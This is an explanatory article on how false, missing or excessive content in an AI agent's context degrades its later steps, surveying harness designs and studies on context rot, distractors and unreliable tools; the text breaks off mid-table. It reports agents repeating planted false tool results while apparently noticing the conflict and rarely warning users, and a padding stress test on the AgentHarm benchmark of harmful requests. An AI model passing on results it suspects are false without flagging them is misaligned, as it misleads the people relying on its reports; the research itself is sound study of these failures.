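# How errors, gaps and flawed earlier reasoning in an AI agent's context affect its later decisions

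## What is in an agent's context, and why does its quality matter?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, to carry out a task over many steps. The model only turns text into more text. The software around it, known as the harness, runs the commands the model writes and passes the results back for the next step. Coding agents, which read, edit and test software, work this way, as do agents that search the web or handle customer requests.

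A model's context is the text it receives when it produces its next output. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next except what the harness puts into that text, so the agent has to base its next decision on it, including any faults in it. The context may contain a false statement, lack a fact that the task needs, or record a string of the agent's own mistakes. How much each of these changes the next decision is an empirical question. The answer matters more as runs grow longer, because an agent can now take hundreds of steps before a person reads any of them.

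### One pass of the loop

In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues compared the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python. It starts a list with two messages, the general instructions and the task. It sends the whole list to the model, runs whatever command comes back, appends the output to the list and sends the list again. It never removes anything from the list, and it stops when the work is finished or it reaches a cost or step limit.

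Larger harnesses add stages to this loop. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw share a design in which the harness checks the length of the text after each tool result. If the text has passed a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Before compaction, the context only grows, and *FlowPlan* (2026) notes that every call to the model receives the whole conversation so far.

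One input to the model and its reply make a turn. (OpenAI uses the word for the longer stretch from a user's message to the agent's final answer.) Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives a small example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. It takes four turns:

1. The harness assembles its instructions, the tool definitions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the user's standing instructions, the current directory and, last, the request. The model replies with a reasoning trace, meaning the intermediate text it writes before acting, and a command that prints README.md. The harness runs the command and appends the trace, the command and the text of the file.
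2. The model receives all of that. Bolin skips the middle of the job, but a natural second reply is a command that writes a diagram into the file. The harness runs it and appends the result.
3. With the finished edit now on record, the model replies that it has added a diagram of the client/server architecture. The reply contains no tool call, so the loop stops and control returns to the user.
4. The user objects that the diagram is missing the bike shed. The harness appends the objection to everything above and calls the model again.

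Suppose the README was out of date and described a server that the project had dropped a year earlier. The diagram would then show the server, and the message in turn 3 would mention it. By turn 4, the context would contain the same error three times: in the file, the edit and the model's own report. Codex labels each message with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), but the role doesn't indicate whether the content is true or whether two statements come from the same source.

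### Who wrote what

The parts of a context come from quite different hands.

| Part of the context | Who writes it | In the README task |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions and tool definitions | The harness's developers, and outside suppliers of extra tools | How to call the shell |
| Notes on permissions and surroundings | The harness, from a template | Writable folders, current directory |
| Standing instructions | The user or the user's colleagues | Conventions for this project |
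| User messages | The user | The request, the complaint about the bike shed |
| Documents and tool results | Whoever wrote the file or web page, or the program that produced the output | The text of README.md |
| Earlier replies and tool calls | The model | The edit, the report that it was done |
| Reasoning traces | The model | The plan for the diagram |
| Summaries | The model, on the harness's or the provider's instructions | None yet |
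| Memory (notes kept outside the context and loaded later) | Often the model, in an earlier session | None yet |

The user's own words are usually a small part of an agent's context. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) measured how mini-SWE-agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, used tokens (words or pieces of words) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Reading and searching files took 76.1% of the tokens, and code the agent read early in a run stayed in the context whether or not it still mattered.

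Harnesses also add to the context during a run. Barbaste and colleagues found that Aider sends lint errors and test failures back to the model as a new message, and that Hermes, another open-source harness, inserts a user's mid-run message into the latest tool result, preceded by a marker.

Old text tends to stay in the context even after it stops being true, partly because keeping it saves computation. Providers can reuse the computation from an earlier call only if the new context begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Bolin explains that when the working directory changes during a conversation, Codex therefore appends a new message instead of editing the earlier one. The context then names two current directories, and the model has to go by the later one. This is probably harmless for a directory, but correcting a mistaken finding in the same way leaves both the mistake and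 the correction in the context.

Reasoning traces used to be an exception because providers discarded them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in its documentation for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, describes input and output carrying over from step to step while the reasoning is discarded. Newer models can keep their reasoning. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a setting that includes the available reasoning from all earlier turns in the next input. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and all the Fable and Mythos models, among those that keep earlier reasoning by default, whereas older models stripped it out. A flawed argument from turn 2 can therefore remain in the model's context at turn 200, so results from experiments on models that discarded their reasoning may not apply to current ones.

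Keeping the reasoning also makes the context harder to repair. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 returns an error if a developer has altered the messages before a block of reasoning. This is meant to stop competitors from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. But it also means that a harness that removes a false tool result from an earlier message must either discard the reasoning that followed or use an editing method Anthropic supports, such as its compaction service.

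Summaries and memory raise a different problem because they replace or outlive the text they came from. Codex's current compaction returns a list that includes an encrypted item, which developers cannot read or check. *Agents' Last Exam* describes a design in which the harness builds memory into the system prompt, next to the behavioural rules, so a guess the model saved earlier can later appear alongside its instructions.

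### Horthy's four properties

Practitioners call managing all this "context engineering". One of its best-known advocates is Dex Horthy of HumanLayer, a company that builds tools for coding agents. In *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, Horthy (2025) argues that because the model's next step depends only on the context, a user can influence that step only by changing what the context contains. He names four properties of the context to optimise but does little to define them. The README task shows roughly what each one means.

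- Correctness: the statements in the context are true. An out-of-date README fails here.
- Completeness: what the task needs is there. If no file mentions the bike shed, the diagram will lack it.
- Size: there is no more text than the task needs.
- Trajectory: the record of earlier steps sets a pattern worth continuing.

He then ranks incorrect information as the worst problem a context can have, followed by missing information and then too much noise. He does not rank trajectory.

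Horthy illustrates a bad trajectory in *No Vibes Allowed* (2025), a conference talk. An agent makes a mistake and the user yells at it, then it makes another and the user yells again. Horthy says the most likely continuation of that conversation is another mistake and more yelling. A model trained to predict text may simply extend the pattern in its context, without needing the motive that Horthy jokingly attributes to it.

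The ranking is Horthy's claim from experience, and he has a product to sell. His post ends by launching CodeLayer, HumanLayer's coding tool, and his talk ends with a recruiting pitch for it. He is open about this, acknowledging in one of the post's headings that he clearly has something to sell, and he reports failures as well as successes. But his evidence is a handful of his own team's projects, none of which varied one fault while holding the others fixed. Others have since picked up the ranking. *Slop is a Skill Issue*, a set of slides by an engineer at Mercury Technologies, lists the same order and ends with thanks to HumanLayer, but it includes no test and so adds no evidence that the order is right.

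False information is arguably the worst problem an agent's context can have, because an agent that lacks a fact can sometimes notice the gap and look for it, while a false statement gives it no reason to look. Horthy adds that one misunderstanding at the research stage can lead to thousands of bad lines of code, so he wants people to review research and plans before the code is written.

However, the categories are less separate than the ranking suggests. One of Horthy's own failures was a seven-hour attempt to remove a dependency from a Java library. By his account, the research did not go deep enough into the chain of dependencies and included the false assumption that certain classes could be moved. The incorrect information looks very much like a result of the missing information. In the talk, he says that agents without enough background "will make stuff up". If gaps regularly turn into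 false statements, researchers who compare the two need to specify at what point they measure them.

The ranking also doesn't account for how much of each problem is present. One wrong file name among 500 correct ones may do less damage than 300,000 tokens of irrelevant logs. Although noise comes last on Horthy's list, he gave special weight to keeping the context small and dense in an interview Chroma published as *Dex Horthy on Agents and Context Engineering*. His rule of thumb in the talk was that results start to get worse once about 40% of the context window (the most text a model can be given) is full. Claude Code's window was then about 168,000 tokens, so the threshold was about 67,000. Current Claude models take a million tokens, and it's unclear from the talk whether the threshold should grow with the window. Anthropic still warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count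 grows, an effect known as context rot.

*Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) proposes a different list: relevance, sufficiency, isolation, economy and provenance. It draws on vendors' designs and on Vishnyakova's own work building a system of several agents. Sufficiency and economy roughly match Horthy's completeness and size. Isolation means keeping the output of one step or agent out of decisions it has no bearing on. Her example of poor isolation is a long reply from a banking system that stays in the context for every later step. Her list leaves out Horthy's correctness but includes provenance, a record of where a statement came from, which his does not. In the README task, provenance would have shown that the three mentions of the old server all came from one source.

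### How small errors compound

A fault in the context can matter even if it causes no obvious mistake. It may make each later step only slightly less reliable, but over a long run these small losses add up.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the arithmetic, with assumptions similar to ones that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had used in 2023. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gets any one step right. If every step has the same *p*, the steps are independent and no error is ever put right, then the probability that *t* steps all succeed is *p*^*t*. To find the task length *H* that the agent completes with probability *s*, set *p*^*H* = *s* and take logarithms:

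*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Step accuracy *p* | Chance that 100 steps all succeed | Length completed half the time (*s* = 0.5) | Length completed nine times in ten (*s* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | about 7 steps | about 1 step |
| 0.99 | 37% | about 69 steps | about 10 steps |
| 0.999 | 90% | about 693 steps | about 105 steps |

When *p* is close to 1, *H* is nearly proportional to 1/(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. LeCun called such models doomed in a slide on the subject. Sinha and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula, that a gain that looks trivial on a single step can multiply the length of task a model completes. If a flaw in the context lowered step accuracy from 99.9% to 99%, the length of task the agent could complete would shrink by a factor of ten, though a test of single steps would barely show the change.

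Both assumptions are doubtful for real agents. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy fell over the course of a run, which makes *p*^*t* too optimistic. Part of the drop came from length alone. In models that answered without a reasoning trace, part also came from seeing their own earlier errors in the context, an effect called self-conditioning. The steps are also not independent, because they all draw on the same context, and this makes *p*^*t* too pessimistic. Suppose half of all runs start from a sound README and never fail, while the other half start from a bad one and get each step right 98% of the time. Average step accuracy is 99%, so the formula gives a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. The true figure is 57%, because all the failures occur in the runs that started from the bad README.

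The second assumption, that one error makes the whole task fail, is plainly too strict for an agent that can run tests or hear from its user, as the complaint about the bike shed shows. The formula is still useful as a baseline. Sinha and colleagues plotted their models against an imaginary one with a constant step accuracy of 99%. If a model's accuracy starts above that line and then falls below it, the model is getting worse as its context fills.

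## How much harm does length do when nothing in the context is false?

Suppose every file in the README task is accurate and one of them mentions the bike shed. The agent could still leave the shed out of the diagram. It may have read 200,000 tokens of unrelated code. It may have opened files about a tool shed and a bike rack, which are distractors (text that resembles the needed information but does not answer the question). Or the line about the bike shed may be in the middle of the context.

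A long context often has all three problems at once, and people who complain about long contexts rarely say which one they mean, even though each has a different remedy. If the problem is the number of tokens, deleting almost anything helps. If the problem is distractors, deleting unrelated logs achieves little. If the problem is placement, repeating the key fact near the end may be enough.

### Chroma's test of 18 models

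The best-known test of long contexts is the needle in a haystack, in which a tester hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model about it. By 2025 leading models had near-perfect scores, but the question usually shared words with the hidden sentence, so models could find it by simple word matching. For *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on harder versions. They work at Chroma, which makes a search database for AI applications and stands to gain if developers prefer short contexts.

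To isolate the effect of length, they kept the question and the needle fixed and changed only the amount of text around them. They tested eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the needle gave the answer, to write every week. In all their experiments, performance fell as the input grew, but the rate of decline depended on the text.

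- **Similarity.** They wrote eight needles per question, some worded much like the question and others more loosely related to it. Given a short input, the better models coped with both. As the input grew, they lost the loosely related needles faster.
- **Distractors.** They added sentences such as the best advice from a college *professor*, or from a classmate in *high school*. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further. Some did more damage than others, and the differences widened with length.
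- **Text order.** All 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order. This is odd, because a stray sentence ought to stand out more in a coherent essay. Hong and colleagues offer no firm explanation.
- **Placement.** The needle's position made no notable difference. In a separate test, where models had to copy out a long run of "apple" containing a single "apples", they put the odd word in the right place most often when it came early.

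Models from different developers also failed in different ways. When distractors were present, GPT models tended to give confident wrong answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 more often said they could find no answer. For an agent, reporting that no answer was found is probably less harmful than giving a wrong one, because the agent can then search again.

Hong and colleagues also tested models on 306 questions about a user's past chats, a task closer to ordinary use. Each model answered once from the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once from only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting models reason first raised both scores but didn't close the gap. The two versions differ in length, distractors and the position of the relevant passages, so we can't tell which of these was responsible.

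### Length without distractors, and distractors without length

A model can find a fact in a long context and still fail to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues tested these abilities separately. They took short problems in maths, general knowledge and coding and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the facts and the question. To test retrieval, they had the model recite the problem word for word in a separate run. With 30,000 tokens of padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

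They then removed the distraction in stages, first by replacing the essays used as padding with blank space. In one example, a model received three short equations followed by 25,000 spaces. It correctly calculated that x2 was 100, but three lines later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and stopped without solving the problem. Next, they masked the padding, so that the model could not attend to it and only the distance between the facts and the question grew. Accuracy still fell by between 7.9 and 50 points at 30,000 masked tokens, depending on the model and the task. It also fell when they moved the facts next to the question, after the blank space, by up to 20% for Llama and up to 17% for Mistral-7B.

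These large effects come from two small open models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths, about 3 on coding, 1 on general knowledge and none on adding up listed numbers. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school maths. The results for Claude are hard to trust because the same row of figures appears under two different tasks. So length alone can hurt, but the harm was already much smaller in the top models of early 2025 than in the two small ones.

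Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the opposite experiment in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* Their maths problems are only a paragraph or two long, so length is unlikely to explain any errors. Each problem gives the numbers of different kinds of shops on several campuses and asks for one of those numbers, which takes two to five steps to work out. The researchers added between 1 and 15 true but irrelevant statements about other shops, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

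On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Accuracy fell less for final answers than for the steps. Distractors did more harm on problems with more steps. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent for Grok-3-Beta of 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones. The larger exponent can't hold all the way from one distractor to fifteen, since it would take Grok-3-Beta's error rate from 57% to more than 200%. The trend towards greater harm on problems with more steps is therefore more believable than the formula.

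Yang and colleagues also found that training on problems with distractors helps a lot. A small Llama model solved 36% of problems with distractors after training on problems without them, and 78% after training on heavily padded problems. Susceptibility to distractors is therefore at least partly a gap in training, which developers can close.

### Why attention spreads thin

Part of the explanation lies in attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from earlier tokens. For each new token, one attention head (a model has many, spread over many layers) does the following:

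1. It computes a score for every earlier token, which is higher the better that token matches what the head is looking up.
2. It raises *e* to the power of each score.
3. It divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the weights add up to 1. This step is called softmax.
4. It adds up the information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights.

Because the weights must add up to 1, every extra token takes a share. Suppose one relevant item scores *m* higher than each of *N* competitors, which all score the same. Its weight is

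*e*^*m* / (*e*^*m* + *N*)

With *m* = 7, *e*^*m* is about 1,097, which gives:

| Competitors *N* | Weight on the relevant item |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 |

Each competitor gets far less weight than the relevant item, but there are so many of them that their weights add up to most of the total. Keeping half of the weight on the relevant item requires a margin *m* of ln *N*, so *m* must grow by 2.3 points for each tenfold increase in competitors. A trained model may well have that margin, and most irrelevant tokens score far lower than this example assumes, so the table shows a tendency, not the accuracy of any real model.

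Dilution of attention can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy still fell in Du and colleagues' masked condition, where the padding had an attention weight of exactly zero. They suspect that training biases models towards certain positions, which would make a model worse at linking tokens across distances that were rare in training.

### The best of many distractors

Real competitors don't all score the same, and the more of them there are, the higher the best one is likely to score. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, turn this into a theorem. (By "poisoning" they mean the effect of confusable text, with no attacker involved.) They assume a single attention step and a single needed item, whose score is never above some limit γ. The scores of the *N* distractors are independent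 draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Finally, if the weight on the needed item drops below a set threshold, the model answers correctly with probability at most *a*, roughly its chance of guessing right. The argument then takes four steps:

1. There is a score *b*, equal to γ plus a constant, such that a single distractor above *b* is enough to push the needed item's weight below the threshold.
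2. One distractor stays below *b* with probability Φ(*b*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. All *N* of them stay below *b* with probability Φ(*b*/σ)^*N*.
4. Accuracy is therefore at most *a* + (1 − *a*) Φ(*b*/σ)^*N*.

Suppose *b* is three standard deviations above the average distractor and guessing never works. About one distractor in 740 then scores higher than *b*, so accuracy can be at most 87% with 100 distractors, 26% with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000.

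To stop the ceiling from falling, γ has to grow roughly as σ√(2 ln *N*). This growth is slow, and going from a thousand distractors to a million raises the requirement by only 41%. But it is a minimum, because the proof counts only the strongest distractor and ignores the combined weight of the rest. In the equal-competitors example, that combined weight required a margin of ln *N*.

The theorem's *N* counts only text that competes with the needed item. A million tokens of blank log lines might contain almost no effective distractors, while a folder of 300 near-identical records might contain 299. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the theorem hard to refute because nobody can tell from a context how many effective distractors it contains. Ghaffari and colleagues checked the other assumptions inside two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. Gemma's scores were clearly not normally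 distributed, and at 100 sentences neither model's scores were independent. Even so, the highest distractor score in Llama averaged 93% to 97% of the predicted value. In Gemma it was close to the prediction at 20 and 100 sentences but about 50% too high at 50 sentences.

Their tests of what models actually answer give the theory mixed support:

- GPT-4o had to pick out one fact from a passage that also contained decoys. It was right in 10 of 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences and in 8 of 10 with 300, 500 and 1,000. Every error was a decoy. The theorem predicts a continuing slide, though, and ten trials are too few to tell a plateau from a slow decline.
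- In a second test, the context always held 300 records, about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were perfect when the other records were unrelated or shared only a topic with the right one. When all the records had the same wording and differed in the name and the answer, Claude fell to 89% and GPT-4.1 to 97%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant.
- Gemma-3-4B found a secret code every time among 400 sentences of filler. With 50 other sentences, one decoy code cut its accuracy to 67%, two cut it to 33% and five to 7%.

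The dramatic Gemma result came from decoys that had exactly the same wording as the true sentence except for the number, and nothing in the text marked the right code. The decoys therefore made the context contradictory, which is a different fault from adding a distractor. A model guessing among the candidates would score 50%, 33% and 17%, close to the actual results from 15 trials at each setting.

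A fourth experiment is the most useful for agents because it tests contexts of up to 512,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 answered the same 100 questions at seven context lengths, and each question required combining two paragraphs. It got 66% exactly right at 4,000 tokens, 65% at 32,000, 59% at 128,000 and 57% at 512,000. The researchers also tested giving it only the 16 paragraphs that best matched a keyword search. At the longest setting, on questions where the search kept both needed paragraphs, accuracy was 71% with the shortened context and 60% with the full one. But the search missed a needed paragraph in 21% of cases, which cancelled most of the gain. Keeping 192 paragraphs instead of 16 raised overall accuracy to 64%, compared with 57% for the full context, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

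The position of the key document mattered in one of Hong and colleagues' smaller tests. Gemma-3-4B answered 40 questions from 20 documents and got 52.5% right when the key document came first, but 32.5% to 40% when it came elsewhere. Hong and colleagues did not see this "lost in the middle" effect in their larger models. When the key document stayed first, increasing the number of documents from 10 to 30 did not change Gemma-3-4B's accuracy.

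### Padding an agent's context

All of these tests require a single answer, but an agent has to keep to its task over many tool calls. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent harmful requests and harmless counterparts, along with simulated tools such as web search and posting on X. The study used the easiest version, which includes step-by-step instructions, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding.

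Random tokens placed after the task cut GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast, which has a context window of two million tokens, fell to zero, mostly between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points. GPT-5's score on harmless tasks was stable, but the researchers tested it only up to 10,000 tokens because of the cost.

The content of the padding mattered for GPT-4.1-nano. On harmful tasks, passages of fiction did the least damage, followed by encyclopedia articles on a related subject and then random tokens. Descriptions of other tasks did the most damage, even though the prompt told the model to ignore them. This fits the distractor experiments. But Grok 4 Fast broke down at about the same length whatever the padding was, which looks more like a limit on length itself.

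Both models also did worse with random padding after the task than before it. In the simplest agent loop, the task comes first and tool results accumulate after it, so a long run has the worse layout. Random tokens are not much like tool results, but Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell with length even when the history was ordinary and free of errors.

Padding the context raised the refusal rate in one model and lowered it in another. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful requests without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half the starting rate according to its results section. These changes don't show that length made one model safer and the other more dangerous, because Grok also could no longer carry out harmless tasks at that length, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect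 that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals. Some refusals came only after the agent had called a tool, which is a more practical concern. In Grok 4 Fast, these late refusals made up a larger share of all refusals as the context grew.

### How much of the effect is left in late 2026

Most of the models above are more than a year old, and scores on long inputs have risen steeply since. A common test is the eight-needle version of MRCR v2. The model receives a long conversation in which the user makes several very similar requests, and it must reproduce the reply to a particular one, so the test combines length with distractors. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) collected results in March, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* added results for two more models in September.

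| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

OpenAI's best score in the longest range rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in about six months. The strongest model now shows almost no context rot when finding one passage among several similar ones. These results are also evidence against interpreting Horthy's 40% rule as a share of the advertised window, because Grok 4 Fast failed at 5% of its window, while GPT-6 Astra makes few errors with a million tokens.

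Models still do worse in longer contexts on tasks that chain many lookups together. GraphWalks fills the context with a list of links between nodes, and in its harder version the model has to follow links outward from a starting node (breadth-first search). agentpedia.codes reports scores for this version from the Claude Mythos 5 system card. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1.

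Some of that drop comes from the task getting harder rather than from context rot. Hong and colleagues point out that a longer GraphWalks input is also a bigger graph. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents version at a million tokens, so it can still read individual links at that length. It makes errors when it has to use many links in sequence, much as distractors hurt most in the five-step maths problems.

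An agent's work is usually closer to breadth-first search than to finding one passage. Neither benchmark requires the model to act on what it finds, so a near-perfect MRCR score doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra would follow its instructions equally well with 800,000 tokens of tool output in its context. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks, but its context window holds only one million, so the result must also depend on what the model keeps in its notes and what the harness drops or summarises.

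## What does an agent do with false information in its context?

An agent new to the project has no reason to doubt the out-of-date README in the diagram task. But if the README also said that Python lists start at index 1, it would contradict what the model learned from the large amount of Python in its training data.

A language model draws on both its trained knowledge and its context each time it produces a word, with no separate step for settling conflicts between them. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, cite earlier work that found that some attention heads specialise in the context and others in trained knowledge. Which source the model follows depends on the claim, how often it appears and what else is in the context, and researchers have varied each of these.

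### Tools that return wrong answers

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a code executor for arithmetic, and a sub-agent (a second model that summarises documents for the first). They collected normal tool results and changed only the part relevant to the answer. For a question about Germany's chancellor, they changed the search results to name Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the office.

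They counted how often the agent repeated the false content in its final answer, which they called the adoption rate. A high rate proves little by itself, because an agent that doesn't know the answer has to rely on the tool. So they also measured adoption only on items that the same model got right without a tool, and called this the override rate.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
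|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some of the adoption in web search is reasonable, because facts such as who holds an office may have changed since the model was trained. Adoption was higher for facts that change quickly, but the override rate was above half even for facts that never change. All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

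Most of the 14 models were small or open. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 also adopted roughly half of the false results, with override rates of 33% to 40%. The study did not include any GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

The agents often detected that something was wrong. Two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the arithmetic runs in which they adopted the false result, and most of those traces contained the correct value. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result warned the user, and most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer. Yang, Song and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three models, and these separated true from false arithmetic results almost perfectly. So the models had the information they needed to question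 the tool's result, but they often repeated it anyway.

Reasoning still helps. Both sizes of Qwen adopted fewer false results from all three tools when they reasoned first, and the larger model's adoption rate in web search fell from 76% to 58%. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found a similar effect in four agents using deliberately faulty tools on a real file system. Removing the reasoning raised the share of runs that ended in a confident wrong answer by 8.3 percentage points.

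Researchers planted all of these faults, and a tool's natural mistakes may be less persuasive. *ToolGate* (2026) studied ordinary errors by image-analysis tools. When the agent already had the right answer and the tool was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). However, a model labelled which tool results were wrong, and two labelling runs disagreed on 35% of the items.

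It's also unclear whether stronger models resist false information better. In tests by Yang, Song and colleagues, larger models generally adopted less of it, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found the reverse when agents could consult a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by their links to other items. The agents adopted the network's output wholesale, and those with stronger models did so more completely, even when they had better alternatives of their own.

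### How plausible the claim is

The search experiment used three kinds of false value:

- The agents adopted real values that were once correct, or easy to confuse with the right one, 68% of the time.
- They adopted invented names and implausible numbers or dates 37% of the time. One example was "Teslan Fengrave" as chancellor.
- They adopted the correct answer to some unrelated question 13% of the time. One example was "11" as chancellor.

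The agents adopted invented names almost three times as often as real values of the wrong kind. Whether a claim looks like an answer to the question seems to matter more than whether it refers to anything real. In arithmetic, the agents adopted 36% of results that were off by a factor of up to two and 25% of those that were further off.

Sun and colleagues varied how plausible a passage was while holding the model's own view constant. They first found questions that a model answered the same way regardless of wording. They then showed the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if the model answered that a boulder had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the cause might be Mars's gravity in the plausible passage and a dance party in the absurd one.

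In one version of the task, the model was told to rely only on its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 clearly failed to ignore the passage, scoring 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage was absurd and 33.7% when it was plausible. These scores are an imperfect measure of belief in falsehoods, because the plausible passages came from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer, and some may have been as correct as the model's own answers.

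Plausible errors are also harder for agents to detect. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that agents treated a tool failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The agents reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% overstates how well they detect false values.

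In some tasks, who supplies a false claim affects whether agents adopt it. When Yang, Song and colleagues presented the false search content as information from the user, six models adopted it 77% of the time, about the same as when it came from the search tool. With arithmetic, adoption fell from 40% when the wrong output came from the tool to 2% when it came from the user. The two conditions also differed in whether the agent had access to the tool, so the source may not explain the whole gap.

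### Copies that look like confirmation

The three mentions of the old server in the README task did not corroborate one another, because they all came from one file. Similarly, three newspapers support a story more strongly than one does if each checked it, but not if they all reprinted the same agency report.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether models make this distinction. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that no model could already know they were false, and asked the models whether each claim was true. Without a supporting report, the models accepted almost none. The table gives the share they accepted when news reports from invented outlets supported the claim.

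| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Ten identical copies | Three copies, labelled as one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% | 100% |

Copies of a report had a very large effect on the two small models, although ten copies had less effect than three. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with copies, which was not statistically significant. But it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, even though rewording a report is easy and doesn't make it independent.

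A label saying that the three copies were all reprints of one story made no significant difference to the small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when the label was present, although it had accepted 64% after one report. If it had counted the three copies as one source, it should have accepted about 64% again, so it may have taken the label as a hint that the claim was false.

Repetition can also outweigh the reputation of a source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or product. The models generally preferred a government source to a newspaper, and either to a private individual or social media user. But when the researchers showed the same social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. Naming two social media users above a single table had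 much less effect, so the models were responding more to the repeated text than to the number of sources.

That seems to conflict with one of Metales and colleagues' results, in which Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Schuster and colleagues tested the same small model. The results may differ because one study asked models to choose between two claims and the other asked whether a single claim was true.

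*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared the effects of repeated and distinct evidence. Models were given contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and documents that all opposed their initial answer. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on 63% of questions when the documents were distinct and on 70% when they were paraphrases of a single document. The other three models showed the same pattern. For Llama, distinct documents were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive than distinct documents as the number grew.

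### Whether anything contradicts the claim

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, come close to testing Horthy's claim that incorrect information is worse than missing information. They kept an agent's instructions, tools and settings the same and changed only what its searches returned. The agent answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages and was scored on how many words its answer shared with the correct one.

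| What the searches returned | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
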